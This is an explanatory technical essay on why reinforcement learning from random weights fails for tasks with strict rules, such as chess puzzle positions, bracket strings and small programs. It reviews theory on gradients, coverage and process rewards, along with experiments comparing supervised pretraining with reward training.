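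A short calculation shows why. Assume that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, and let $t$ be the training time. Under reward training $p$ grows at the rate $\|\nabla_\theta p\|^2 = p^2 \|\nabla_\theta \log p\|^2$. Imitation increases $\log p$ directly, at the rate $\|\nabla_\theta \log p\|^2$. If that last quantity stays roughly constant, call it $g^2$, then starting from $p_0$ the times needed are about

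$$t_{\text{reward}} \approx \frac{1}{g^2 p_0}, \qquad t_{\text{imitation}} \approx \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{g^2}$$

The ratio is 168 to 5 for balanced brackets with two symbols and $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ to 63 for the chess board. Razin and colleagues prove a gap of the same form, in which reward training needs at least on the order of $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ steps, while imitation needs at most on the order of $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. Their proof covers linear models with a small learning rate and inputs that do not interfere with one another, so it is only a guide for transformers.

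Modern optimisers rescale small gradients, but this doesn't solve the problem. Razin and colleagues point out that an optimiser such as Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so an input with a tiny gradient still has little influence compared with the others. This explanation doesn't fit the chess generator, which has no separate inputs. An optimiser could in principle magnify the generator's tiny gradient if the exact gradient were available. But the gradient has to be estimated from samples, and when they all earn −2, the estimate contains only noise. For long outputs from random weights, the scarcity of successes is therefore a more basic problem than the size of the gradient.

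Razin and colleagues used reward to train the pretrained language model T5-base on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, and it reached an average training reward of 0.101. They also tried three higher learning rates, three higher sampling temperatures (which make the output more random) and three entropy bonuses, but none of the nine runs did better. With the strongest entropy bonus, the reward fell to 0.011. An initial round of imitation raised the average reward to 0.537. Their explanation is that an entropy bonus produces a gradient, but with so many possible outputs, the gradient is unlikely to point towards reward. The same explanation fits the three runs in the chess ablation, which differed only in the size of this bonus.

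### The base-model barrier

A bound on the gradient describes how fast one method moves, but it doesn't establish whether a cleverer method could learn from the same rewards with far fewer samples. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) answers that question for a simplified class of models.

In this analysis, the network's internal features are fixed, and training adjusts only a final linear layer that turns those features into token probabilities. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. The reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise. Some setting of the weights must also score the correct next token at least $\gamma$ above every other token whenever the tokens before it are correct. A large margin $\gamma$ makes the task easy to learn.

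Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the base model writes the correct response to a prompt. If $\alpha$ is the same for all prompts, a variant of the policy gradient brings the error down to $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward queries of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. A reward query is one request to score one output. The term $1/\alpha$ is the familiar waiting time for a success, and $1/\gamma^2$ is roughly the number of successes from which a linear model must learn before it has the rule. A model that gives the correct response a probability of 1% can improve quickly. For uniform sampling $\alpha = k^{-N}$, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the response.

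In practice, $\alpha$ varies from prompt to prompt. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile as the value that $\alpha$ falls below on the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Theories of pretraining call closely related quantities coverage. To get the overall error below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs a number of reward queries roughly equal to the reciprocal of this quantile. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of responding correctly on nine prompts out of ten and is no better than uniform on the tenth. Reward training can then reach an error of about 10% with few queries, but going well below that may take on the order of $k^N$ queries.

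They also prove matching lower bounds. Any learner that has only the base model and a reward on finished responses needs this many queries on some tasks, so the barrier isn't specific to policy gradients. A better pretraining algorithm can't remove it in general either. With too few labelled examples, any such algorithm can end up no better than uniform on the hardest share of prompts. Ordinary imitation already gets those prompts right without reward once there are clearly more examples.

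These are worst-case results in which the base model supplies samples for exploration, usually mixed half and half with uniform ones. The guarantee is weaker for the ordinary procedure, in which the policy learns only from its own outputs. That procedure is guaranteed to succeed on a prompt only with a probability close to the base model's average chance of being correct. For a model with random weights that average is practically zero, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. This agrees with the calculations for brackets and chess boards, though it doesn't prove that training must fail.

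Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate the barrier with an artificial task that fits their assumptions, with responses of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. After imitation training, the model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ for 4 of the 32 typical prompts. They then ran 4,000 steps of reward training with 1,024 samples per step. Rewards on finished responses improved none of these four prompts, but did improve prompts where the correct response was more likely at the start. This is expected, because a response with a probability below $10^{-12}$ will almost certainly not appear among about 4 million samples.

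### Checking every token

The exponential cost disappears if the reward arrives during writing. A process reward scores intermediate steps. In the version that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study, the learner can ask after each token whether everything so far is correct. If the answer is no, it draws another token for the same place, and it moves on only after finding the right one. Even a uniform guesser finds each token in about $k$ attempts, so a whole response takes about $Nk$ attempts instead of $k^N$. For 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 31, that is 1,240 instead of $4.5 \times 10^{59}$. The full bound on the number of queries becomes, again up to logarithmic factors,

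$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(Nk + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

In the artificial task, process rewards did raise the average probability of a correct response on the four prompts where outcome rewards had failed.

The same change would make the chess example far easier. Drawing whole boards at random, it takes about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ boards to get one with permitted symbols on all 64 squares. If a checker rejects each wrong symbol immediately, each square takes 31/13, or about 2.4, symbol draws, and the whole board takes about 153.

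The theorem makes the strong assumption that a checker is always right about unfinished responses. Such a checker is easy to write for the format of a chess position, but not for the quality of half a puzzle. A process reward could therefore have taught the chess generator to produce legal positions without teaching it which of them make good puzzles. Experiments are needed to find out whether weaker kinds of partial credit work in practice.

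### Many valid outputs

Chess positions and balanced brackets differ from the theorem's setting because they have many correct answers. The natural replacement for $\alpha$ is the combined probability of all valid outputs, the $p$ of the earlier calculations, which can be far larger than the probability of any one of them. With two symbols, a random generator produces a particular string of 40 brackets with probability $2^{-40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$, but it produces some balanced string about once in 168 draws.

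The probability $p$ that a random output is valid depends on how fast the number of valid outputs grows with length, compared with the number of all outputs. If there are about $v^N$ valid outputs among $k^N$ possible ones, then $p$ is about $(v/k)^N$. For brackets, $v$ is close to 2. When $k$ is also 2, the exponential factor disappears and $p$ declines only slowly with length. When $k$ is 31, even six and a half billion valid strings are far too few for a random generator to have a realistic chance of producing one.

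A process reward also needs a new definition when many outputs are valid. It should accept a partial output if some valid completion exists. For brackets, this means the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and enough places remain to close any open brackets. The checker then accepts one or two of the 31 tokens at each place, so a uniform guesser needs on average between 620 and 1,240 draws for a string of 40.

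The theorem's account of learning after the first success doesn't directly apply to tasks with many valid outputs either. It assumes one correct response per prompt, so reinforcing a success can only help. In these tasks, a policy gradient reinforces the particular output that succeeded. The network may generalise from it, for instance by learning that digits never belong on squares, which makes other valid outputs more likely too. But it may instead learn to repeat that one output, which earns full reward for validity.

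## Has the same failure been seen in other rule-bound tasks?

If the chess generator failed because legal positions are rare among random strings, other generators should fail for the same reason. A direct test would train a model from random weights on a task with strict rules and give rewards only for finished outputs. Such tests are scarce because researchers usually train a generator by imitation first. Many failures that resemble the chess result occurred in models that had some pretraining.

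### Why few researchers start from random weights

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) explained in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* why they avoided starting reinforcement learning from random weights. They worked on translation, summarization and image captioning, and wanted to reward a network for whole sentences instead of only training it to predict the next word. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ possible sentences of 10 to 30 words. They considered this far too many for a network that begins by choosing words at random.

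Partial credit would not have solved the problem. One of their rewards, ROUGE-2, is the share of the two-word sequences in a reference text that also appear in the output. Suppose both texts have 20 words and the network picks uniformly from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 19 × 19 = 361 ways for a pair to match, each with a probability of $10^{-8}$, so only about one random output in 280,000 would receive any reward.

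Ranzato and colleagues therefore started from a network that had already learned next-word prediction. Their method, MIXER, at first applies the reward only to the end of each sentence and trains the rest by imitation, then gradually extends the reward to the whole sentence.

Early generators of drug-like molecules were also trained first on databases of known molecules. Reward training then shifted these pretrained networks, called "priors", towards molecules with useful properties. The generators wrote molecules as SMILES strings, in which letters stand for atoms and pairs of matching digits mark where a ring closes, so a single unmatched digit makes the string invalid.

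These choices reflect what researchers expected from random weights, but they are not experimental evidence. Reward training was also difficult after imitation. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reported that MIXER was very sensitive to its learning rate and to the schedule for extending the reward. Training became faster and more stable with a better estimate of how much each word contributed to the final reward. Poor settings can therefore ruin a run from any starting point, and they may have contributed to the failures below.

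### Learning to write programs from random weights

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, came much closer to a direct test. Their network read English instructions about a small scene and wrote a program to carry them out. For an instruction to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue, the correct program is

`move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`

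The network was trained without examples of correct programs. It received a reward of 1 if running its program produced the right final scene, and 0 otherwise. Its weights were random at the start, except that it represented English words with GloVe vectors. These had already been trained on ordinary text, so they gave the network information about English but not about how to write programs.

Plain REINFORCE from random weights made no progress in this setting, much as reward training had failed in chess. Guu and colleagues got it to learn with a small change, a 15% chance of ignoring the policy and choosing at random. The selected runs then reached the right final scene after five instructions in 44.6% of tests with beakers of coloured chemicals, 37.3% with rows of shapes and 33.9% with people on a stage.

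More randomness had not helped the chess generator, whose output was already close to noise. The program writer had a different problem. If all tokens are about equally likely, a short program is far more probable than a long one, by a factor of 100 in an example from Guu and colleagues, so the network finds short programs first. Once one of them earns a reward, training makes it even more likely, and the network stops sampling others. With random exploration, the network continues to sample some of the others.

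The task was also much easier than writing a chess position. The program above has only six tokens in the form the network wrote, compared with 77 for a position. Guu and colleagues also cut their training examples into pieces of one or two instructions, so the network could earn a reward after getting only those right.

Programs sometimes earned the reward by accident. In the same scene, `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` also gives the right result, because the man in the yellow hat happens to wear a red shirt and position 1 happens to be the right place. This program would fail in another scene, and Guu and colleagues call such programs spurious. They found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the correct result, and almost none of them captured the meaning of the instructions.

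A network that learns from spurious programs can score well in training for the wrong reasons. In one training example, a method closely related to reward training gave 88.7% of its probability to a program that identified a person by position in the row, although the instruction described the person's clothes. In later tests, the network referred to people only by position.

#### Finding successes is not enough

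Another experiment in the same study bears on the flat reward surface. The gradient of the expected reward weights each successful program $z$ by its current probability $\pi_\theta(z)$. Guu and colleagues compared this with a normalised weight:

$$q_{\text{reward}}(z) = \pi_\theta(z), \qquad q_{\text{normalised}}(z) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\sum_{z'} \pi_\theta(z')}$$

The sum includes all successful programs found for the same example, so their normalised weights always add up to 1. This amounts to increasing the logarithm of the chance of success, as imitation does, instead of the chance itself.

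Both versions searched for successful programs in the same way. With the ordinary weights, the median accuracy after five instructions was 0.0%, 0.6% and 0.0% in the three kinds of scene. With the normalised weights, it was 48.3%, 34.3% and 33.5%. So even when a search can find successes, the ordinary gradient may give them too little weight to learn from. Guu and colleagues point out that random exploration also evens out the weights, which may partly explain why it helped REINFORCE.

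Normalisation alone would not have fixed the chess generator, because it had no legal positions to reweight. Normalisation works only if the search finds at least one success, which it often does for short programs.

On the beaker task, REINFORCE began to improve only after 40,000 training steps, averaged over five runs. If Guu and colleagues had stopped after 100 steps, the length of the published chess curves, they would have recorded a complete failure. The chess generator, however, probably had a far smaller chance of a first success than the beaker model did.

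### Completing strings of brackets

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language*, Dietz and Klakow (2021) gave a learner the beginning of a bracket string and trained it to supply the missing closing brackets. For example, the answer for `[(){` is `}]`. With several kinds of bracket, the learner has to remember the order of the unclosed brackets, not just count them.

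The system's controller started with random weights and chose actions, such as reading the next symbol or storing it in a memory. It learned by REINFORCE from whether the final answer was right. A second small network learned to match closing brackets to opening ones, using an ordinary supervised loss. The system had only a few thousand weights and ran on a laptop. Training began with short strings and moved to longer ones when the system solved 95% of the tasks at its current level.

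Trained from random weights, the system generally performed poorly. It earned rewards, but it settled on strategies that worked for short strings and failed on longer ones. Very short strings can be completed without using the memory properly, and this strategy was hard to unlearn. The result is closer to a spurious program than to the chess failure.

Dietz and Klakow then wrote a correct strategy by hand and trained the controller to imitate its actions. They stopped this training early and added noise to the weights, so that the controller could not reliably solve even short strings. With reward training from this starting point, the controller mastered strings of 100 symbols. It was still improving on strings of 1,000 symbols when the experiment reached its time limit.

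This is a direct comparison between random weights and a pretrained start, but it is hard to assess because Dietz and Klakow published no success rates. They found that the usual scores were a poor guide to whether the system had learned the real procedure, so they judged it by reading its sequences of actions. Readers can't tell how many random starts Dietz and Klakow tried or how badly each one failed.

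They also removed several causes of failure by changing the training. Starting with somewhat longer strings helped, and so did first training on matching single brackets. Random exploration, which Guu and colleagues needed, mostly did harm here because one wrong action can corrupt the memory for the rest of the string. Because the results depended so much on these choices, another change might have made the runs from random weights succeed too.

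### Rewarding a small language model for being understood

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) uses reward to imitate one part of how children learn a language. A "speaker" model reads a passage and writes a summary. A "listener" model reads only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The listener does not change during training. The speaker's reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one.

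Stöpler and colleagues describe one of their experiments as training from scratch, but the speaker, a T5 model with 60 million weights, was briefly pretrained before it received any reward. It began with random weights and went through several rounds of next-word training on 70 million tokens of web text. After that, training alternated between next-word prediction and the summary game, so the imitation never stopped completely.

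The reward did not rise in any of the four runs, and the speaker's output soon turned into nonsense. In exploratory runs, Stöpler and colleagues also mixed in supervised training on summaries of news articles, but this did not help. When they started from the published version of T5, which has the same design but far more pretraining, the reward rose within 240 steps. Part of the gain came from longer summaries that copied more of the passage.

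As in the chess result, a weak starting model learned nothing from reward, but here the reward worked differently. Any text counts as a summary, so there were no invalid outputs with a fixed penalty. When Stöpler and colleagues deleted or scrambled more and more of a passage, the listener's answers got worse gradually, so a somewhat better text would on average have earned a somewhat higher reward. Perhaps the speaker's early summaries contained so little information that the reward depended mostly on how easy the question was to guess. The rewards would then have varied, but the speaker could have learned almost nothing from that variation about what to improve.

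Another difference is that this speaker had learned something about English before its output declined into nonsense, while the chess network had no skill to lose. The decline suggests that the updates themselves did damage.

Poor tuning could well explain these failures. Stöpler and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings by searching with the fully pretrained T5, then used the same settings for all reported experiments. Updates that suit a well-trained model may be too large or too noisy for a weak one. The researchers list a broader search, longer training and more data among the next steps. The four runs are evidence that this training setup fails after brief pretraining, but none of them started from random weights.

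### Pretrained models that do not know the format

A large language model can write fluent text and still earn no reward because the scoring program can't find its answer. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports this failure in a card game where the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Reward training without prior supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not improve a pretrained Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion weights in any run. The model wrote long, rambling replies from which the scoring program could not extract an answer.

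The policy gradient therefore provided no learning signal, as in chess, but the cause was much less fundamental. The model could already write text and do some arithmetic, but it had not learned to present its answer in the expected format. A short round of SFT can teach this, and a clearer prompt or a more tolerant scoring program might also have solved the problem.

The study's other results fit this reading. After initial SFT, the model solved 11.5% of games when the rules differed from those it had practised. Reward training raised this to 15.0%, while an equal amount of further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. Initial SFT was therefore useful, but more of it made the model worse at adapting. Reward training could not restore the lost performance when it began from a model with far too much SFT.

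The researchers see no conflict with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved without SFT, because the two projects started from different base models. A model that already follows formatting instructions does not need SFT to make its answers readable.

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used SFT for the same purpose in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. Their scoring procedure needs special tags around the reasoning and the final answer, and the base model, Qwen3-14B, did not produce these tags reliably. After SFT and reward training, accuracy on a set of heart-related questions rose from 36.2% to 50.2%. They attribute the gain to the two stages together, so it does not establish that SFT was necessary.

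A format that the model produces only sometimes is also a much smaller obstacle than one it never produces. Ahmadi and colleagues compared six answers per question. If the base model had used the tags correctly only 10% of the time, 47% of these groups of six would still have contained at least one readable answer. At 1%, 6% of the groups would have. The model could probably learn the tags through reward training from such a start, but more slowly.

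#### Diagrams of business processes

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. For each model, they ran reward training with and without a preceding round of SFT on 1,552 examples. They call the version without SFT "untrained", but it had gone through pretraining and general instruction training.

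A diagram counted as valid if a program could read it and it had at least two elements. An invalid diagram scored −1. A valid one scored the average of three marks between 0 and 1. The syntactic mark measures how well the diagram follows 16 rules of the notation, such as the rule that every branch must join up again. The pragmatic mark measures how easy the diagram is to read. The semantic mark measures how closely it matches a reference diagram. The table shows the results for 105 new descriptions, with marks averaged over the valid diagrams.

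| Model and training | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, reward only | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |
| Llama, SFT then reward | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Qwen, SFT only | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Qwen, reward only | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 | 94 |
| Qwen, SFT then reward | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |

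For Llama, SFT before reward training raised the syntactic mark by 0.262, the pragmatic mark by 0.049 and the semantic mark by 0.036. These figures differ slightly from the gaps in the table because they cover only descriptions for which both versions produced a valid diagram. For Qwen, SFT made no significant difference to the syntactic or pragmatic mark, and it lowered the semantic mark by 0.032.

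Rombach and colleagues conclude that Llama needed SFT. They argue that without it, all the diagrams in a group were similarly poor, so comparing them gave the model little more than noise. This would be a milder form of the chess failure, since Llama still produced 88 valid diagrams without SFT, more than twice as many as after SFT alone. However, those valid diagrams were of poor quality and broke some of the finer rules of the notation.

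Their other runs cast doubt on the claim that SFT is "indispensable". They tried six versions of the reward, two of which were mathematically identical but coded separately. Without SFT, Llama reached a syntactic mark of 0.664 with one of the identical rewards and 0.839 with the other, although the second run produced only 39 valid diagrams. With a reward that gave extra weight to the semantic mark, Llama reached 0.867 and produced 93 valid diagrams without SFT, but reached only 0.801 and produced 38 valid diagrams after SFT.

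In the published results, averaged over all six rewards, SFT before reward training raises Llama's syntactic mark by only 0.04, from 0.80 to 0.84, and lowers Qwen's by about the same amount. The number of valid diagrams rises from about 68 to 84 for Llama and from 92 to 100 for Qwen. The gap of 0.262 is statistically significant, but the test accounts for differences between the 105 descriptions, not for random variation between training runs. A single pair of runs is weak evidence about the starting point, because two identical rewards can lead to such different models.

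The wider literature on SFT before reward training is similarly divided. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the benefit depends on the circumstances, and that some researchers have found that SFT makes later reward training worse. In some of the work it covers, researchers found that bugs in the training software explained why some alternatives had seemed better than the usual order of SFT followed by reward training. After they fixed the bugs, the usual order performed best.

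The table lists the runs without SFT or other extensive training for the task. Only the program and bracket experiments started reward training from random weights. The others had results similar to the chess case but started from models with some pretraining.

| Study and task | Starting point | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guu and colleagues, programs | Random weights, pretrained word vectors | 1 for the right final scene, otherwise 0 | No progress with plain REINFORCE; 34–45% accuracy with random exploration |
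| Dietz and Klakow, brackets | Random weights | Given for a correct completion | Strategies that worked only for short strings |
| Stöpler and colleagues, summaries | Next-word training on 70 million tokens | Overlap of the listener's answer with the correct one | No increase in four runs; output became nonsense |
| *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, card game | Pretrained Llama 3.2 | Given for a correct answer in readable form | No improvement; replies could not be scored |
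| Rombach and colleagues, diagrams | Instruction-trained Llama 3.1 | Average of three marks, −1 if invalid | 88 of 105 valid, low syntactic mark; varied widely with the reward |
| Rombach and colleagues, diagrams | Instruction-trained Qwen 2.5 | Average of three marks, −1 if invalid | 94 of 105 valid, marks similar to or better than with SFT |

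## What does supervised pretraining supply?

The chess generator with random weights failed because it never learned to write legal positions, while the pretrained Llama failed in the card game mainly because it lacked the answer format. So pretraining may contribute three separate things: a high enough probability of writing valid outputs for reinforcement learning to use, internal features that track the rules, and a format that the scorer can read.

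Of these contributions, the probability of valid outputs has the strongest evidence. Researchers can measure it before the first reward (it was 99.07% in the chess study), and there is also a theory behind it. The card game showed that format matters for language models, but in chess format is hard to separate from validity, because a string in the wrong format is an illegal position. There is good evidence that imitation creates internal features that track rules, but it is much less certain whether those features help later reward training.

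### How much one example can teach

A network that spreads its probability evenly over 31 tokens receives $\log_2 31 \approx 4.95$ bits of information when it learns which token comes next. A chess position has 77 tokens, so one example provides at most about 381 bits.

The chess reward has three possible values, so it can provide at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per position, and only if all three are equally common. In general it provides the entropy of the reward:

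$$H(R) = -\sum_r p_r \log_2 p_r$$

where $p_r$ is the share of positions that earn reward $r$. At the start of the main chess run, about 98.85% of positions were legal but dull, 0.93% were illegal and 0.22% were puzzles. That gives 0.10 bits, so the generator had to write about ten positions for each bit.

| Signal | Bits per position |
|---|---|
| Imitation, network with even probabilities | at most 381 |
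| Reward, all three values equally common | 1.58 |
| Reward at the start of the main chess run | 0.10 |
| Reward when every position is illegal | 0 |

*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same comparison for language models. The information in supervised learning grows with the number of tokens, while a policy gradient gets roughly the same amount from each output, regardless of length. At one bit per output, the 5.3 million outputs used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero carried about 660 kilobytes of information. Each reward also takes more computing than a training example, because the model must first write a whole output. The essay *bits per sample* multiplies these two disadvantages.

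These figures overstate the advantage of imitation in two ways. First, the 381 bits apply only to a network that knows nothing. Once the network gives the right token a probability of 90%, that token carries only 0.15 bits. Second, most of the information is about one particular position rather than the rules of chess. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that an example doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so a model trained by imitation has to absorb all of them. The rewards for $k$ sampled answers to a prompt carry at most $k \times H(R)$ bits, but all of those bits are about whether the answers succeeded.

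*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats it as a puzzle that so little information can change a large model so much. An experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests an answer. They froze a pretrained Qwen model with about 7 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the network. Reward training raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%, while imitation with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

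Some of that gain may come from how the model presents its answers. Elsewhere the paper lists a score of 88.2% for the same model before reinforcement learning, taken from another team's evaluation. The starting score therefore seems to depend a lot on how evaluators prompt the model and read its answers. Either way, 26 bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems. The model must already have had one, unlike a network with random weights, and the reward made it use that method more reliably.

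### Learning the parts before the whole

Supervised pretraining corrects each token separately, given the correct tokens before it, so a model can learn what makes a position legal before it has generated a complete legal one. With reward training, the model must generate one first.

Very simple statistics already make an enormous difference. Suppose the network has learned only which tokens belong on squares and how often each one appears there. Every real position has one white king and one black king, so each appears on 1/64 of the squares. If the network now fills each square independently at these average rates, the chance of exactly one king per side is

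$$64 \times 63 \times \left(\frac{1}{64}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{62}{64}\right)^{62} \approx 0.14$$

With uniform sampling, the chance of passing this test was $5.3 \times 10^{-28}$. Raising it to 14% doesn't require any knowledge of how pieces relate to one another. A fully legal position must meet further conditions, but such a generator would probably produce some legal positions within a few batches.

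The reward for finished positions would not register most of this progress. As a rough model, suppose that each of the 77 tokens has the same independent chance of breaking no rule:

| Chance that a token is fine | Chance that the whole position is legal |
|---|---|
| 50% | $6.6 \times 10^{-24}$ |
| 90% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 46% |
| 99.99% | 99.2% |

Going from 50% to 90% is a large improvement in imitation, and the next-token loss falls accordingly. Yet at 90%, only about 2% of groups of 64 positions contain a legal one. Nearly all the visible gain in legality comes at the end, after the network has learned most of what it needs.

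Experiments with artificial languages support the idea that networks learn simple relationships first. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of four-token sequences generated from random grammars. It recorded when the loss reached the best level possible from the neighbouring token alone, and then when it reached the best level possible from all three earlier tokens. In a simpler version with two tokens, training time grew in proportion to the vocabulary size when each symbol had many possible expansions, but only with the square root of that size when each symbol had few.

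*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) describes how a network can get from such local patterns to the structure of a whole string. The network groups tokens that are related to what it must predict, then combines those groups into larger ones. But the order may differ between tasks. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), based on five-token strings from a small artificial grammar, argues that transformers generalise from the most abstract patterns in their data.

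For chess, "local" can't simply mean close together in the string. Vertically adjacent squares are eight tokens apart, so the rule against adjacent kings links tokens at several distances. The rule is still simple in that it involves only two pieces.

### Internal features that track the rules

A generator that uses only average frequencies puts the right number of kings on the board 14% of the time. To do so almost every time, a generator must track which kings it has already placed. So a network that has learned to predict the next token well probably represents some facts about the unfinished board.

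The most direct evidence for such representations comes from models that predict moves in board games. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes, small separate models that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is right 52.95% of the time, so the probes had to be clearly more accurate than that.

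These early probes were themselves small neural networks, so they may have computed part of the answer themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe is enough if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of predicting its colour. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the network's activity, so it can do little computation of its own. The probe was highly accurate by the fourth layer. The researchers also fitted a probe to a network with random weights for comparison, since even an untrained network passes on some information about its input.

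A readable feature might still play no part in the model's predictions. To test this, the researchers changed the model's internal activity so that it represented a different board, for example one with a disc on a square that had been empty. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to confirm that the board representation causes the model's outputs.

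Chess models behave similarly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a model that produces a legal move 99.8% of the time after training from random weights on the moves of 16 million human games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) uses a separate linear probe for each of the 64 squares, which classifies the square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece.

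The puzzle generator's task differs from that of these models. A move predictor has to reconstruct a board it is never given, while the puzzle generator writes the board itself and has access to every square it has filled. The generator may therefore need fewer internal features, perhaps only a record of which kings are missing and which squares are under attack.

It is also unclear how much the features contribute to reward training. In the theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the learner has suitable features from the start, but with a uniform policy it still needs an exponential number of outcome rewards. Good features therefore can't replace a reasonable chance of success, although they should help a network generalise from each success. One could test this by resetting only the output layer of a pretrained network, which would remove most of its probability of writing legal positions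 but leave its features intact.

### The coverage principle

The share of valid outputs is a crude measure of a good starting point. A model could repeat one legal position forever and score 100%, yet reward training would have nothing to choose between. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that takes into account whether a model leaves out responses that the data contain. Let $\pi$ be the distribution from which the training data come and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. The coverage profile is

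$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\left[\hat\pi(y \mid x) \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{N}\right]$$

where $x$ is a random prompt and $y$ a random response to it from the data. In words, draw a prompt and a response from the data, and check whether the model gives that response at most $1/N$ of the probability it has in the data. The profile is the share of draws for which this is true. Despite its name, it measures missing coverage, so a low value is good.

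The number $N$ corresponds to the sampling budget in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a scorer picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this to work. If a reference policy solves a task, best-of-N sampling with roughly $N$ samples falls short of that policy by at most about $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, where $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is measured against the same policy. Best-of-N sampling involves no training, but several earlier studies found that its results predict a model's performance after reinforcement learning well.

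#### Why a lower loss can mean worse coverage

Suppose that 90% of the responses in the data are of one kind and 10% of another, and that only the rare response earns a reward. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the common response | 99.9% | 30% |
| Probability of the rare response | 0.1% | 70% |
| Imitation loss | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{50}$ | 10% | 0% |
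| Chance that 50 samples include the rare response | 5% | nearly 100% |

Model A has the lower loss because it predicts the common response better. But it gives the rare response only a hundredth of the probability that response has in the data, so 50 samples will usually not include it. Model B fits the data poorly but is a much better starting point for training with this reward.

The two measures differ because the loss is an average and coverage describes a tail. Apart from a constant, the loss equals the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ over the data, which is the KL divergence. The coverage profile is the share of cases in which this logarithm is at least $\log N$. A small average does limit the tail:

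$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

This bound is often useless for long outputs, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. If the total divergence is 20 and we want to miss no more than 10% of responses, the bound is about $10^{87}$ samples.

The study's main theorem shows that next-token training can reach good coverage even when the KL divergence is huge, and the new bound has no explicit dependence on length. As an extreme example, suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the data and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, the model that fits the examples best gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the model misses only 0.1% of the data, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.001 for every $N$ above 1.

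Imitation also favors coverage directly, because a model loses $\log N$ in log-likelihood on each training response to which it gives $N$ times too little probability. A model with many such gaps is therefore unlikely to fit the data best. For a simple family of models with $d$ adjustable parameters, trained on $n$ examples, the coverage profile is of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on a reasoning task about graphs (networks of points and links). During training, the KL divergence improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage better predicted the share of problems that the model solved within $N$ attempts. They therefore suggest choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by a tournament. They compare each checkpoint with every other on held-out examples and select the one whose largest coverage gap against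 any other is smallest.

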